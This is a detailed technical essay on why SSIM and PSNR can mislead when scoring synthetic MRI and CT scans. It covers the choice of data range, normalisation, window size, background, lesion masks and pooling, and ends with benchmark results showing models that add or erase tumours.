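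In 2023 the organisers of SynthRAD, a contest for models that generate CT scans, found that many scans contained values outside the range they had assumed for SSIM and PSNR. In a forum post, *Updated calcuation of evaluation metrics*, the organiser evihuijben (2023) announced that the team had widened the range from [−1,000, 2,000] to [−1,024, 3,000] and now clipped all scans to it. If L is the width of the range, this made the constants 80% larger. After rescoring, entries moved by less than a third of a place on average, and by three places at most. The ranking of models within one contest can therefore stay nearly the same despite a poor choice of L, provided that every model is scored with the same value. The same can't be assumed when comparing scores from papers that use different values of L.

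### Negative intensities

SSIM is designed for intensities that start at zero, as they do in photographs. CT values can be negative, and many MRI researchers introduce negative values through z-score normalisation, which subtracts a scan's mean intensity from each voxel and divides by the standard deviation. Tissue of average brightness then has a value near zero.

Suppose a normalised scan runs from −3 to 5, so that L = 8 and C1 = 0.0064. In one window the reference mean is −0.05 and the generated mean is 0.05, a difference of little more than 1% of the range. The luminance term is

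$$l = \frac{2(-0.05)(0.05) + 0.0064}{(-0.05)^2 + (0.05)^2 + 0.0064} = \frac{0.0014}{0.0114} = 0.12$$

Adding 5 to every pixel of both scans changes their means to 4.95 and 5.05 and the luminance term to 0.9998. Each scan looks the same as before, and the difference between them is unchanged. The contrast and structure terms also stay the same, since they depend only on deviations from the local mean.

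The luminance term becomes negative when the two window means are further apart on opposite sides of zero. For means of −0.5 and 0.5, it is −0.97. If the model has also reversed the pattern in that window, with a structure term of −0.9 and equal contrast, the two negative terms multiply to a high score of 0.88, even though both the brightness and the pattern are wrong.

Adding a constant fixes this but also affects the score. The larger the constant, the smaller any brightness error is relative to the means, and the closer the luminance term gets to 1. For MRI, the natural choice is to let zero mean no signal. For CT, adding about 1,000 puts air at zero.

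Gourdeau, Duchesne and Archambault measured the effect on real models in *Limitations of the Structural Similarity Index in Medical Image Synthesis Evaluation* (2021). They trained two models to generate T2 scans from T1 scans, with strictly positive intensities, and computed SSIM as usual. Then they subtracted the mean tissue value from the same images, to mimic z-score normalisation, and computed SSIM again.

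| | SSIM with positive intensities | SSIM after subtracting the tissue mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.895 | 0.774 |
| Model 2 | 0.891 | 0.784 |

Both scores dropped by more than 0.1, and the ranking reversed because model 1 lost 0.014 more than model 2, over three times the original gap between them. An equal drop for every model would only make papers with z-scored images look worse next to others. In later work on a public collection of brain tumour scans, the team found the same two effects, a large downward bias and a smaller error that varies with image quality and intensity distribution.

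Two models are a small sample, and these two were already nearly tied, but near-ties are common in this field. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model that brightened the tumour and the best model that did not differed in SSIM by only 0.005, well below the 0.014 difference that Gourdeau and colleagues produced by subtracting a constant.

### Normalisation before scoring

Min-max normalisation, one alternative to z-scoring, brings two scans to a common scale by setting the darkest pixel in each to 0 and the brightest to 1. Some groups first clip extreme intensities, such as the top and bottom 5%, so that a few odd pixels do not determine the scale.

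In *Five Pitfalls When Assessing Synthetic Medical Images with Reference Metrics*, Dohmen, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice matters. They took T1C scans of 100 brain tumour patients and applied a gamma transform, raising every intensity to the power 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, this leaves black and white unchanged and brightens everything between them, so 0.25 becomes 0.57. They then multiplied all intensities by 1.2 and compared each altered scan with its original, using different normalisations and three rules for L: the range of the original, that of the altered scan, and the joint range of both.

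SSIM rose with L, as the formula predicts, but fell when the researchers first grouped the intensities into 256 levels. Min-max and z-score normalisation gave noticeably different scores for the same pairs of scans because they match different properties. Min-max normalisation gives both scans the same end points, which cancels the factor of 1.2 but leaves the gamma transform. Z-scoring matches the overall mean and spread, and creates negative values. Each procedure is defensible, and a paper that reports only "SSIM" could have used any of them.

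In the larger benchmark, Dohmen and colleagues applied eleven kinds of distortion to 100 brain slices, each at five strengths. One distortion added a constant to every pixel. Without normalisation, its median SSIM was 0.29, lower than for any other distortion, including heavy noise. Any of the five normalisations they tried made the scans identical again and raised the score to 1. The black background, where SSIM is most sensitive to brightness, probably explains most of the low score.

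Normalisation also changed which distortions lowered SSIM most. Ghosting is an MRI artefact in which a faint, displaced copy of the head overlies the image. Without normalisation, SSIM for ghosting was 3% above the median for all distortions. After min-max normalisation, it was 61% below. This is probably because the ghost pushes a few pixels below zero, so min-max normalisation raises the whole background to dark grey and the luminance term drops sharply there.

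Clipping can also hide errors in T1C scans, because the enhancing part of a tumour is often among the brightest tissue in the image. If a group clips the top 5% of intensities in both scans, a tumour that the model made much too faint may still reach the upper limit, and clipping then removes the error before the score is computed.

### The size and shape of the window

Wang and colleagues used an 11×11 pixel window with Gaussian weights, so pixels count for less the further they are from the centre. With the usual standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, a pixel five steps from the centre along a row has 0.4% of the central pixel's weight, so the outer rim contributes very little. The 7×7 uniform window weights every pixel equally. Its weights are therefore spread slightly more widely than the Gaussian ones, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels in each direction, even though the window is smaller.

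The window has a fixed size in pixels, so its size in the body depends on the resolution of the scan.

| Pixel size | 11×11 Gaussian, full width | 11×11 Gaussian, central part with at least half the peak weight | 7×7 uniform, full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 5.5 mm | 1.8 mm | 3.5 mm |
| 1 mm | 11 mm | 3.5 mm | 7 mm |
| 2 mm | 22 mm | 7.1 mm | 14 mm |

In this example, the model leaves out a small square lesion that is 3 pixels across and 0.10 brighter than the surrounding flat tissue, which has an intensity of 0.50. With L = 1, the windows give the following results.

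| Window | Lowest local SSIM | Pixels whose window touches the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 11×11 Gaussian | 0.26 | 169 |
| 7×7 uniform | 0.37 | 81 |
| 15×15 uniform | 0.70 | 289 |

The lesion fills only 4% of the 15×15 window, so it barely raises the variance, and the dip in the SSIM map is shallow but wide. The total loss over all affected pixels is 70 with the 15×15 window and 39 with the 7×7 window. A larger window therefore makes the missing lesion harder to find in the map but lowers the average SSIM more.

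Strong edges hide errors over a wider strip when the window is larger. The strip extends 3 pixels to each side of the edge for a 7×7 window and 7 pixels for a 15×15 one. The brain's cortex is about 2 to 4 mm thick, so at 1 mm resolution nearly every 15×15 window centred on it also contains a boundary with fluid or white matter.

Smaller windows give noisier SSIM values. If two patches contain only unrelated noise, their true correlation is zero, but the correlation computed from 49 pixels typically differs from zero by about 0.14, and from 225 pixels by about 0.07. These fluctuations largely cancel in the average score, but they appear as speckle in the SSIM map, where a reader might be looking for errors.

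Venkataramanan and colleagues tested which SSIM window best predicts viewers' ratings of photographs. They compared Gaussian windows with spreads of 1 to 6 pixels and uniform windows of matching size. Windows 15 to 20 pixels wide did well on both of their image collections, and 7 to 15 pixels was best when compression was the only distortion. Uniform windows did slightly better than Gaussian ones, although SSIM's original authors had recommended the Gaussian. Switching scikit-image from a uniform to a Gaussian window lowered the rank correlation with viewers' ratings from 0.930 to 0.925 on one image collection and from 0.639 to 0.628 on the other. On a collection of videos the drop was larger, from 0.668 to 0.549.

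Ratings of photographs can't settle which window is best for a tumour, but they do show that the choice has measurable consequences.

Resizing had an even clearer effect. Wang and colleagues advised shrinking large images until the shorter side is 256 pixels, and some programs do this automatically. Venkataramanan and colleagues list three versions that shrink images this way. On the harder picture collection, these reached rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.76, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for the other ten. The SSIM functions in scikit-image and MATLAB do not shrink images.

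Shrinking a 512×512-pixel MRI slice to half its width and height makes each side of the SSIM window span twice as much of the body. Averaging four pixels into one also halves random noise. For two real scans of flat tissue with 3% noise, this raises SSIM from 0.33 to 0.67, although the scans are no better. A model that works at low resolution can get a higher score in the same way if its developers also score it at low resolution.

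### Slices and volumes

An MRI scan is usually a stack of slices. A program can compute SSIM in flat windows, one slice at a time, or in small blocks that extend through several slices. Facebook's fastMRI code scores each slice separately and averages the scores. MATLAB uses blocks by default. MathWorks' *SSIM calculation for RGB images* explains that the function treats a three-dimensional array as having three spatial dimensions unless the user specifies otherwise. It would therefore treat T1, T2 and FLAIR images stored in one array as neighbouring slices.

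The distinction matters most for models that generate each slice separately, because they may make one slice a little too bright and the next a little too dark. Suppose flat tissue has an intensity of 0.50 throughout the reference, and the generated slices alternate between 0.53 and 0.47. A radiologist looking at the scan from the side would see stripes. Within any single slice the tissue is still flat, so only the luminance term changes and SSIM is about 0.998. A block seven slices deep includes the alternation, so its standard deviation is about 0.03, compared with zero in the reference, and SSIM is about 0.5.

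Gourdeau's team trained several 2D models, each on slices cut in a different direction, and compared SSIM computed with 2D and 3D windows. SSIM was too high when they computed it in the plane in which a model had generated its slices, because the 2D windows never crossed the jumps between slices. A fair comparison between a 2D and a 3D model therefore needs 3D windows, or at least slices cut in another direction.

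Blocks have worked well for video, where the third dimension is time. Venkataramanan and colleagues extended the window over several frames and raised the rank correlation with viewers' ratings from 0.668 to 0.729 on one collection, but only from 0.678 to 0.695 on another. Blocks are harder to apply to MRI when the slices are thick. With 1 mm pixels and 5 mm slices, a 7×7×7 block covers 7 mm by 7 mm by 35 mm, so it mixes tissue from quite different parts of the brain. Some software, including Lightning AI's, lets users set a different window size for each direction.

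When SSIM is computed slice by slice, the data range L can be set for the whole volume or for each slice. The fastMRI code uses the maximum of the whole volume for every slice. This keeps the constants equal within a patient, but a dim slice near the top of the head tends to score higher because L is large relative to its intensities. Setting L separately for each slice removes that advantage but gives every slice a different scale.

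### What a paper has to state

Dohmen and colleagues note that many papers on medical image synthesis still omit their normalisation settings, and those are only part of what another group would need. To reproduce an SSIM score, a reader must know:

- the software and its version;
- the value of L, or the rule that produced it, including whether it came from the reference alone or both scans, and from a slice, a volume or the whole data set;
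- K1 and K2;
- the shape, size and spread of the window, the step between windows and the treatment of the image border;
- whether the windows were flat or three-dimensional, and in which plane the slices lay;
- the pixel size and slice spacing at the time of scoring, after any resizing;
- every normalisation step in order, including clipping and added constants, and whether negative values remained;
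- the region that entered the average, such as the whole image or tissue only, and how the authors combined slices and patients.

A methods section can cover most of these settings in a few lines, and a published scoring script can supply the rest. The text could read: "We divided both scans by the 99.5th percentile of the reference volume and clipped them to the range from 0 to 1. We computed SSIM in scikit-image 0.25 with L = 1, K1 = 0.01, K2 = 0.03 and an 11×11 Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, on axial slices with 1 mm pixels. We averaged the SSIM map over brain tissue in each patient, and then over patients."

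## Why the average over an image hides small lesions

Mean SSIM gives every window position the same weight, whether the window covers a tumour, healthy tissue or the air around the head. A missing lesion can lower the average only through the windows that touch it. If a square lesion is n pixels wide, the window w pixels wide and the slice N pixels wide, and the local score falls by d on average wherever window and lesion meet, then

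$$\text{drop in mean SSIM} = d\,\frac{(n + w - 1)^2}{N^2}$$

In a slice of 240×240 pixels, an 11×11 window overlaps a 10×10 lesion at 20 × 20 = 400 of the 57,600 positions. Even if the local score falls from 1 to 0 at all 400, mean SSIM drops by only 0.007. Most omissions lower the mean by less. For example, if the lesion is 0.10 brighter than surrounding tissue with a constant intensity of 0.50, leaving it out lowers the mean by about 0.004, assuming a dynamic range of L = 1 and a uniform window.

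Averaging over more slices or more patients shrinks the drop further. The table assumes a total local loss (d = 1) and a lesion 10 voxels wide in every direction.

| What the average covers | Positions that touch the lesion | All positions | Drop in mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 240×240 slice | 400 | 57,600 | 0.007 |
| A 240×240×155 volume, 3D windows | 8,000 | 8,928,000 | 0.0009 |
| The same volume, scored slice by slice | 4,000 | 8,928,000 | 0.0004 |
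| Ten such volumes in 3D, lesion missing from one | 8,000 | 89,280,000 | 0.00009 |

A model that omits the lesion but scores 0.1 higher in 1% of the volume, perhaps because it reproduces the scalp slightly better, has a higher mean SSIM than one that includes the lesion. The problem is less severe for larger lesions, since omitting a cube 40 voxels wide could lower the mean by up to 0.014.

PSNR dilutes lesions too. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a review of 263 studies, derived how far it moves when a model erases one:

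$$|\Delta \mathrm{PSNR}| = 10\,\log_{10}\bigl(1 + f(r - 1)\bigr)$$

Here f is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error outside it. An infarct (tissue killed by a blocked artery) of 100 mm³ is about 6 mm across and fills less than 0.01% of the brain. If we assume r = 100, the calculated change in PSNR from erasing the infarct is about 0.03 dB. If the rest of the image is extremely accurate, r is larger and PSNR changes more. SSIM is more limited in how much it can change, because a window's score can't fall much below 0.

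Breger and colleagues damaged an MRI slice in five ways, each with a PSNR of 22.6 dB. SSIM was highest, at 0.98, when they cut a hole in the slice, removing a piece of anatomy. It was 0.97 for increased contrast, 0.92 for a change in brightness, 0.64 for noise and 0.63 for JPEG compression. At that PSNR, a black hole in tissue of medium brightness would cover about 2% of the image, so the SSIM of 0.98 roughly equals the share of the image left intact.

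### Empty background

Many groups remove the skull and set everything outside the brain to zero in both scans. Windows that contain only zeros score exactly 1. If they make up 60% of the image and the brain itself scores 0.80, the reported value is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

The background can take up more than 60% of the image. With 1 mm voxels, a 240×240×155 volume covers 8.9 litres, and a 1.4-litre brain fills 16% of it.

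| Share of empty background | Reported SSIM, brain at 0.80 | Reported SSIM, brain at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 84% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Background raises every model's SSIM and shrinks the differences between models. When background fills 84% of the image, a 0.10 difference in SSIM within the brain becomes less than 0.02 over the whole image. A model tested on tightly cropped scans will therefore score lower than an equally good model tested on scans with more background.

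This assumes that the background is exactly zero in the generated scan too. If the model leaves a haze of 0.02 there, which few people would notice on a screen, the luminance term in those windows falls to 0.2. The score in the 60% example then drops from 0.92 to 0.44, even though the brain is unchanged.

In *Five Pitfalls*, Dohmen and colleagues tested how background affects the scores, using the same 100 T1C scans as in their normalisation test. They replaced the lower half of each image with a mirror image of the upper half, which in most patients produced two tumours or none, and compared the result with the original. They repeated the comparison after trimming the images by 3%, after cropping them to a box, and inside the exact outline of the foreground. Although the error in the brain was the same throughout, the scores were very high when background filled much of the image and fell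 noticeably as the team removed it.

### Scoring only the brain or the vessels

Averaging SSIM over the brain alone removes the inflation and makes a missing lesion count for more. In the 240×240 slice with 60% background, the largest possible drop in SSIM for the 10-pixel lesion rises from 0.007 to 0.017. In the volume, it rises from 0.0009 to about 0.006, which is still small.

Some groups already compute SSIM only over the anatomy. *NexOP* (2026), which presents a method for faster scanning on low-field scanners, used an automatic mask to do this. The mask included pixels above an intensity threshold and filled any holes between them, so that dark regions enclosed by tissue still counted toward the score.

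The best case for restricting the region over which SSIM is averaged comes from MR angiography, a scan in which flowing blood appears bright. Akasaka, Fujimoto and colleagues (2016), in *Optimization of Regularization Parameters in Compressed Sensing of Magnetic Resonance Angiography*, scanned one healthy volunteer, discarded 79% of the measurements and reconstructed the images with 100 combinations of two software settings. They flattened each volume into a picture by keeping the brightest voxel along each line of sight. Two radiologists then agreed on a rating from 1 to 5 for each picture, based mainly on how well they could see small vessels.

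SSIM over the whole image hardly tracked the radiologists' ratings. Akasaka and colleagues suspected that the skull, the sinuses and the air around the head caused this. After they applied a brain mask, SSIM ranked the radiologists' favourite first out of 100 and placed all six top-rated images in its first seven. The improvement is large, but the test used only one healthy person, who had no lesion for a reconstruction to lose, and one kind of damage, which affected the whole image fairly evenly.

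de Buck, Jezzard and Hess (2022), in *Optimization of undersampling parameters for 3D intracranial compressed sensing MR angiography*, narrowed the region to the vessels themselves. They wanted to know which measurements a fast scan should keep. Using full scans of two people, they simulated many sampling patterns at six acceleration factors from 5 to 15, and chose the pattern with the highest mean SSIM inside a vessel mask. They justified the score by its agreement with radiologists in earlier work, although Akasaka and colleagues had computed SSIM with a brain mask and used their artery mask for a different measure.

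De Buck and colleagues then tested the chosen pattern separately, scanning seven volunteers with it and with a more conventional pattern. They counted brightness peaks along lines drawn across the images as a stand-in for visible vessels. For a group of very small arteries deep in the brain, the conventional pattern lost 26.5% of the peaks at an acceleration factor of 7.2, compared with 19.5% for the chosen one. At a factor of 15, the losses were 60.9% and 46.7%. They couldn't use SSIM for this test because the volunteers moved slightly between scans, a problem that also affects predicted follow-up scans.

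Vessels are also unusually well suited to masking because everyone has them and the full scan shows where they are. A tumour, however, may appear in the generated scan but not in the reference scan.

### Why irregular masks are awkward

A score such as squared error treats each pixel separately, so researchers can leave out the pixels they don't want. SSIM uses a window of surrounding pixels for each pixel, and near the edge of a mask, part of that window lies outside the mask. Researchers can handle this in several ways, each with a drawback.

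One way to restrict SSIM to a mask is to set everything outside the mask to zero in both scans before computing it. The mask's border then becomes a strong edge that both scans share, and SSIM penalizes errors beside strong edges too little. Another way is to compute the SSIM map from the full images and average it inside the mask, but pixels outside the mask then still affect the result. In *QICOM*, a program for comparing medical images, Mattiussi and Ghotra (2026) changed only the pixels outside the mask in a synthetic image, and masked SSIM fell from 0.843 to 0.800.

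The program had trimmed the mask inwards, but this didn't prevent the problem because the corners of a square window are further from its centre than the sides are. In an 11×11 window, the sides are 5 pixels from the centre and the corners about 7. Mattiussi and Ghotra removed the problem by counting only positions where the entire window fits inside the mask.

This strict rule leaves few windows to score in a small lesion. An 11×11 window does not fit inside a 10×10 lesion, and a 7×7 window fits at only 16 positions. The rule also discards the lesion's outline, which is where SSIM falls most when a uniform lesion is missing. For the large uniform lesion in the earlier example, a strict lesion mask would give an SSIM of 0.984 even if the lesion were missing entirely. The mask has to extend into the surrounding tissue to include the outline.

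Cropping both images to a rectangle around the lesion avoids the problem, because SSIM can then be computed as usual. The rectangle will include some healthy tissue, and the result depends on how much.

### Scoring only the lesion

In *A Systematic Benchmark of Intraoperative Ultrasound-to-MR Synthesis for Brain Tumour Surgery*, Esteban-Sinovas, Cepeda and colleagues (2026) measured how much the ranking of models changes when scoring is restricted to a lesion mask. They trained 48 versions of six models to turn ultrasound taken during an operation into MRI, and tested them on 16 patients. They scored the whole images, then the lesion (the tumour or the cavity left by surgery) within its exact outline, and then the lesion with a 5 mm margin. For the lesion scores, they cropped each slice to a box around the region so that the zeros outside it would not push every score towards 1.

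The table compares two of the versions on T2 images. SwinPix2Pix is a GAN, and ResViT adds a transformer, a network component that relates distant parts of an image to each other.

| Region scored | SwinPix2Pix | ResViT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.807 | 0.730 |
| Lesion, exact outline | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| Lesion with 5 mm margin | below 0.657 | 0.667 |

The GAN led by 0.077 over the whole image and by 0.007 inside the lesion, but fell behind when a 5 mm margin around the lesion was included. Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues concluded that its advantage had come mostly from tissue away from the lesion. With only 20 test scans, a lead of 0.007 means little in either direction, but the loss of the 0.077 lead is harder to attribute to chance. Because adding the margin changed which model scored higher, researchers should choose the margin before they see the scores.

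Their method skipped slices with fewer than 50 lesion pixels, because SSIM needs some area to be computed. A slice whose only lesion is 7×7 pixels has 49 lesion pixels, so it would be skipped. The regional score can therefore also miss the small lesions that the overall mean hides.

A more serious problem, which Dohmen and colleagues point out, is that a score limited to a mask of the reference lesion can't detect a tumour that the model adds to healthy tissue. The false tumour lies outside the mask, so it doesn't change the score unless it is close enough to enter a window used in the calculation. Patients without any lesion have no mask, so the test excludes them, although a false tumour could do them the most harm. Researchers can reduce the problem by outlining tumours in the generated scan too and scoring both sets of regions. The same outlines allow a more direct test, which counts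 the lesions the model kept, lost and added.

Reporting several regions side by side therefore makes sense. *Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) does this for a standard test image, with separate regions for edges, a bright spot and uniform background. For a brain tumour scan, the equivalent regions would be the lesion with a margin, the rest of the brain, and the whole brain.

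### The worst values and the SSIM map

Researchers can also keep the whole SSIM map and summarise it differently, without choosing a region in advance. In *Visual Importance Pooling for Image Quality Assessment*, Moorthy and Bovik (2009) argued that people judge a picture harshly if even a small part of it is bad. They proposed giving more weight to the lowest 6% of local SSIM values, a share they had tuned to viewers' ratings of damaged photographs.

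The simplest way to apply the idea to MRI is to average only the lowest 6% of the local SSIM scores. Suppose every position in the 240×240 slice scores 0.93, until the model omits the 10-pixel lesion and 400 positions fall to 0. The ordinary mean falls by 0.006, while the mean of the lowest 6% (3,456 positions) falls by 0.11.

The published recipe instead divides the lowest 6% of values by 4,000, according to *A Comparative Study of Quality and Content-Based Spatial Pooling Strategies* (2018). If the program then averages all the values, the worst 6% count as practically zero however bad they are, and the slice in the example would score 0.874 with or without the lesion. Anyone who reports a "percentile SSIM" needs to say which version they used.

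Moorthy and Bovik found that weighting low values more heavily clearly improved agreement with viewers' ratings. They acknowledge that an earlier study, which did this in a different way, had found at most a slight gain. Neither result shows whether such weighting helps with lesions, since a viewer rating a photograph is not searching for one small abnormality.

Real SSIM maps also contain many low values unrelated to disease, for example in noisy tissue or where the folds of the cortex are slightly misaligned. These values can fill the lowest 6% and exclude the lesion. The percentage should at least be calculated over the brain alone, because 6% of a 240×240×155 volume is more than a third of a 1.4-litre brain. Within the brain, the lowest 6% is about 84,000 voxels, and the 8,000 positions around a missing cube 10 voxels wide would make up at most a tenth of them.

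The SSIM map shows where the low values are, which a single number cannot. A mean of 0.93 can come from a slight mismatch everywhere or from a perfect match at 93% of positions and a value of zero at the rest, and the two maps look very different. A missing lesion with a sharp edge tends to appear as a compact dark patch or ring, while poor alignment leaves thin lines along the brain's folds. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to view the map beside both scans. With hundreds of patients, the reviewer can use the lowest regional scores to choose which maps to open first.

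## Wrong anatomy with high scores, right anatomy with low scores

A generated scan can get the anatomy wrong by omitting a real lesion, inventing one, or putting the right tissue in the wrong place. A high mean SSIM can rule out these errors only if they lower the score more than harmless changes do. In the controlled experiments below, harmless changes often lower it more.

### Eleven kinds of damage to the same scans

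The most complete test is the benchmark by Dohmen and colleagues, which applied eleven distortions to 100 brain slices. The slices came from T1C scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and had the skull removed and the background set to zero. Six experienced researchers helped the team match the distortions by eye, so that strength 1 was barely visible and strength 5 clearly prevented a diagnosis. The team also trained a program to outline tumours and compared its outlines on each distorted slice with those on the original. The table gives medians over all patients and strengths.

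| Distortion | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | Tumour Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 38.3 | 0.93 |
| Uneven brightness across the image | 0.96 | 28.1 | 0.92 |
| Mid-tones brightened | 0.96 | 21.1 | 0.89 |
| Part of one hemisphere mirrored onto the other | 0.95 | 30.8 | 0.71 |
| Ghosting | 0.93 | 42.2 | 0.97 |
| Local warping | 0.92 | 30.9 | 0.92 |
| Mid-tones darkened | 0.89 | 22.2 | 0.90 |
| Whole image moved sideways and vertically | 0.72 | 21.2 | 0.29 |
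| Random noise | 0.58 | 31.5 | 0.86 |
| Stripes | 0.52 | 33.7 | 0.90 |
| Constant added to every pixel | 0.29 | 17.7 | 1.00 |

In most of these patients, mirroring adds a second tumour or removes the only one. It ranks as the fourth mildest of the eleven distortions by SSIM but the second worst by Dice. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.05, so a distortion's SSIM rank barely predicts its effect on the tumour outlines. Much of that disagreement comes from the added constant, which any normalisation would undo. Without that row, the correlation is 0.41.

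The medians mix weak and strong versions of each distortion. At the lowest strengths, the mirrored strip was narrow and may have missed the tumour. But both medians for mirroring come from the same slices, where the outlines changed a lot while SSIM hardly changed.

### Concentrated and scattered errors

Noise and mirroring give nearly the same PSNR, 31.5 and 30.8 dB, so their squared errors are about equal. Their SSIM scores differ, at 0.58 and 0.95, because the errors are in different places.

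Mirroring leaves most of the image untouched. Suppose the brain fills a third of the slice, so that one hemisphere takes up a sixth. Even if the local score over that whole hemisphere drops to 0.70, the mean is

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.70 = 0.95$$

A local score of 0.70 is plausible because the copied tissue is real brain from the same scan. Its brightness and contrast are mostly right, so the luminance and contrast terms stay high. The structure term falls where the folds of the two hemispheres don't line up, and the false or missing tumour lowers the score only a little more.

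Noise, by contrast, affects every window, including those in the black background. A PSNR of 31.5 dB corresponds to noise of about 2.6% of the data range, which lowers the contrast term to 0.56 wherever the reference is flat. Most of the slice is background, so the low score for noise comes largely from faint specks in the air around the head. The segmentation program still outlined the tumours fairly well on the noisy images, with a Dice of 0.86.

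The added constant scores lowest for a similar reason. Its PSNR implies a shift of 13% of the data range, which cuts the luminance term to about 0.006 in the black background. The tumour outlines didn't change because the outlining program normalises its input.

This also explains the SSIM scores that Breger and colleagues reported for a damaged MRI slice, which were 0.98 with a hole and 0.64 with noise at the same PSNR. LPIPS, a newer metric that compares features extracted by a neural network and gives lower values to more similar images, was 0.08 for the hole and 0.39 for the noise, so it also wrongly rated the hole as the milder damage.

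### Shifted scans and displaced lesions

Shifting the whole image lowered the median SSIM to 0.72, although the patient's anatomy was still correct. Even the smallest shift Dohmen and colleagues tried, 1% of the image size or 2.4 pixels, clearly reduced the score. Their paper *Five Pitfalls* also reports large drops after shifts that a viewer could hardly see.

The luminance and contrast terms change little, since a window moved by two pixels still covers similar tissue. The structure term is far more sensitive. For a pattern of light and dark bands that repeats every λ pixels, a shift of d pixels across the bands gives a correlation of about

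$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\right)$$

With bands that repeat every 10 pixels, the correlation is 0.81 after a shift of one pixel, 0.31 after two and 0.06 after 2.4. After five pixels it is −1, because light bands lie on dark ones. With bands that repeat every 40 pixels, it is still 0.93 after a shift of 2.4 pixels. Misalignment therefore reduces the correlation most in fine detail, and it lowers the score of a sharp generated scan more than that of a blurred one.

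Dohmen and colleagues warped images locally by randomly displacing the points of a coarse grid and stretching the image between them. Even their strong deformations lowered the scores less than the weakest shift of the whole image.

Drawing a lesion in the wrong part of an otherwise correct brain is more dangerous than moving the whole image. If a model places a 10-pixel tumour 30 pixels from its true position, it omits a tumour in one place and adds one in another. By the formula for averaging over a 240×240 slice, each error lowers mean SSIM by at most about 0.007, or 0.014 together. Moving the whole image lowered the median by 0.28, twenty times as much. A radiologist would read the moved scan correctly, but a surgeon who relied on the scan with the misplaced tumour could operate in the wrong place.

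Dice does no better without registration, falling to 0.29 for the moved images. Registering the scans first removes most of the problem. Another option is complex-wavelet SSIM, a variant designed to be insensitive to small shifts and rotations. Its score stayed high for the smallest shifts in the benchmark, but mirrored images also scored 0.92, so it would not reveal a false tumour either.

### Why blurring raises the score

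Blur had the highest median SSIM of all eleven distortions. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so flat tissue and black background stay unchanged and local means barely change. The errors lie along edges, where SSIM penalizes them lightly. The blurred slices also had about one eleventh of the squared error of the noisy ones, even though the researchers had matched the two distortions by eye.

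In *Five Pitfalls*, Dohmen and colleagues blurred scans that already had stripes, noise or a mirrored half. This raised most of the metric scores, especially SSIM. The blur also made the original damage less visible, but the images were still not sharp enough to be satisfactory.

Blurring partly removes noise and stripes, which explains those cases. An example calculation explains the mirrored scans. It uses a window where the reference has fine texture with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the generated scan has the correct mean.

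| Generated texture | Standard deviation | Correlation with reference | Local SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equally strong but unrelated | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated, then blurred | 0.02 | 0 | 0.24 |
| None | 0 | undefined | 0.26 |

Texture in the wrong place adds variance to SSIM's denominator but no covariance to its numerator, so removing it raises the score. A model that can't predict where fine detail belongs therefore scores higher by leaving it out than by placing it at random.

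This matters during training as well as testing. The review *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction* (Noordman, Yakar and colleagues, 2023) lists squared error and SSIM among the usual loss functions, the quantities a network learns to optimise. Training on either tends to favour smooth output where the correct detail is uncertain. If the network is then tested with the same score, that smoothing will improve its result.

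Breger and colleagues give an example from lung CT in which the image with the highest SSIM obscured a tumour. They simulated scans with less than 10% of the normal X-ray dose and reconstructed the images with five methods. The method that best preserved the tumour's shape left grainy noise and had the second-lowest SSIM, 0.73. The method with the highest SSIM, 0.89, produced a very smooth image in which the tumour was much harder to see. It also stretched some of the soft tissue and turned noise into structures that were not in the reference image. This method had the highest PSNR as well.

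The paper's MRI examples are milder. It shows three pairs of brain FLAIR images that two neural networks reconstructed from incomplete measurements. In each pair, the image with the higher SSIM was blurrier and had more ringing (false ripples next to edges). The SSIM scores were 0.84 against 0.78, 0.86 against 0.85, and 0.94 against 0.92.

Breger and colleagues collected these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases prove that SSIM can score the worse image higher, but not how often it does. Terpstra and van den Berg took a more systematic approach in *To SSIM, or to not SSIM*. They simulated blur, noise and patient movement in MRI, then trained a program to estimate the amount of each from a set of metric scores. The program relied most on different metrics for different kinds of damage, so no single metric was best for all of them.

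### Tumours that models add and remove

Synthesis models don't mirror half a brain or add perfectly random noise. Their outputs contain several errors at once, usually with some blur, so results for one isolated distortion may not carry over. Isolated tests do have the advantage that the error is known exactly. SSIM is also computed only from pixel values, so a false tumour that a researcher pasted in gets the same score as an identical one that a network drew. The open questions are whether models make such errors and what scores their images get when they do.

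Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, answered the first question with a deliberately extreme experiment. They trained three kinds of model to turn FLAIR images into T1 images. For each kind, they varied the share of training targets that contained a tumour across eleven levels from 0% to 100%, which made 33 trained models. A separate program with 80% accuracy then classified each generated T1 image by whether it showed a tumour.

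The first kind was a CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections of images. Its discriminator rewards output that looks typical of the target collection. As the share of tumours in that collection rose, so did the share of generated images with a tumour, even though the test patients were the same. The CycleGAN erased tumours when it was trained only on healthy targets and added them to healthy brains when it was trained only on targets with tumours. Dohmen and colleagues intended mirroring to imitate this fault.

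A GAN trained on matched pairs was steadier, though its pixel errors still changed with the training mix. The third kind of model had no discriminator and minimised the average pixel difference. It showed the least bias, but it failed on tumours when its training data contained none. Any model could fail in the same way on a disease too rare to appear in its training data.

The experiment used simulated scans, and nobody would choose its training mixes for a real product. Cohen and colleagues also measured pixel error rather than SSIM, so the experiment shows that models can invent and omit tumours but does not answer the second question.

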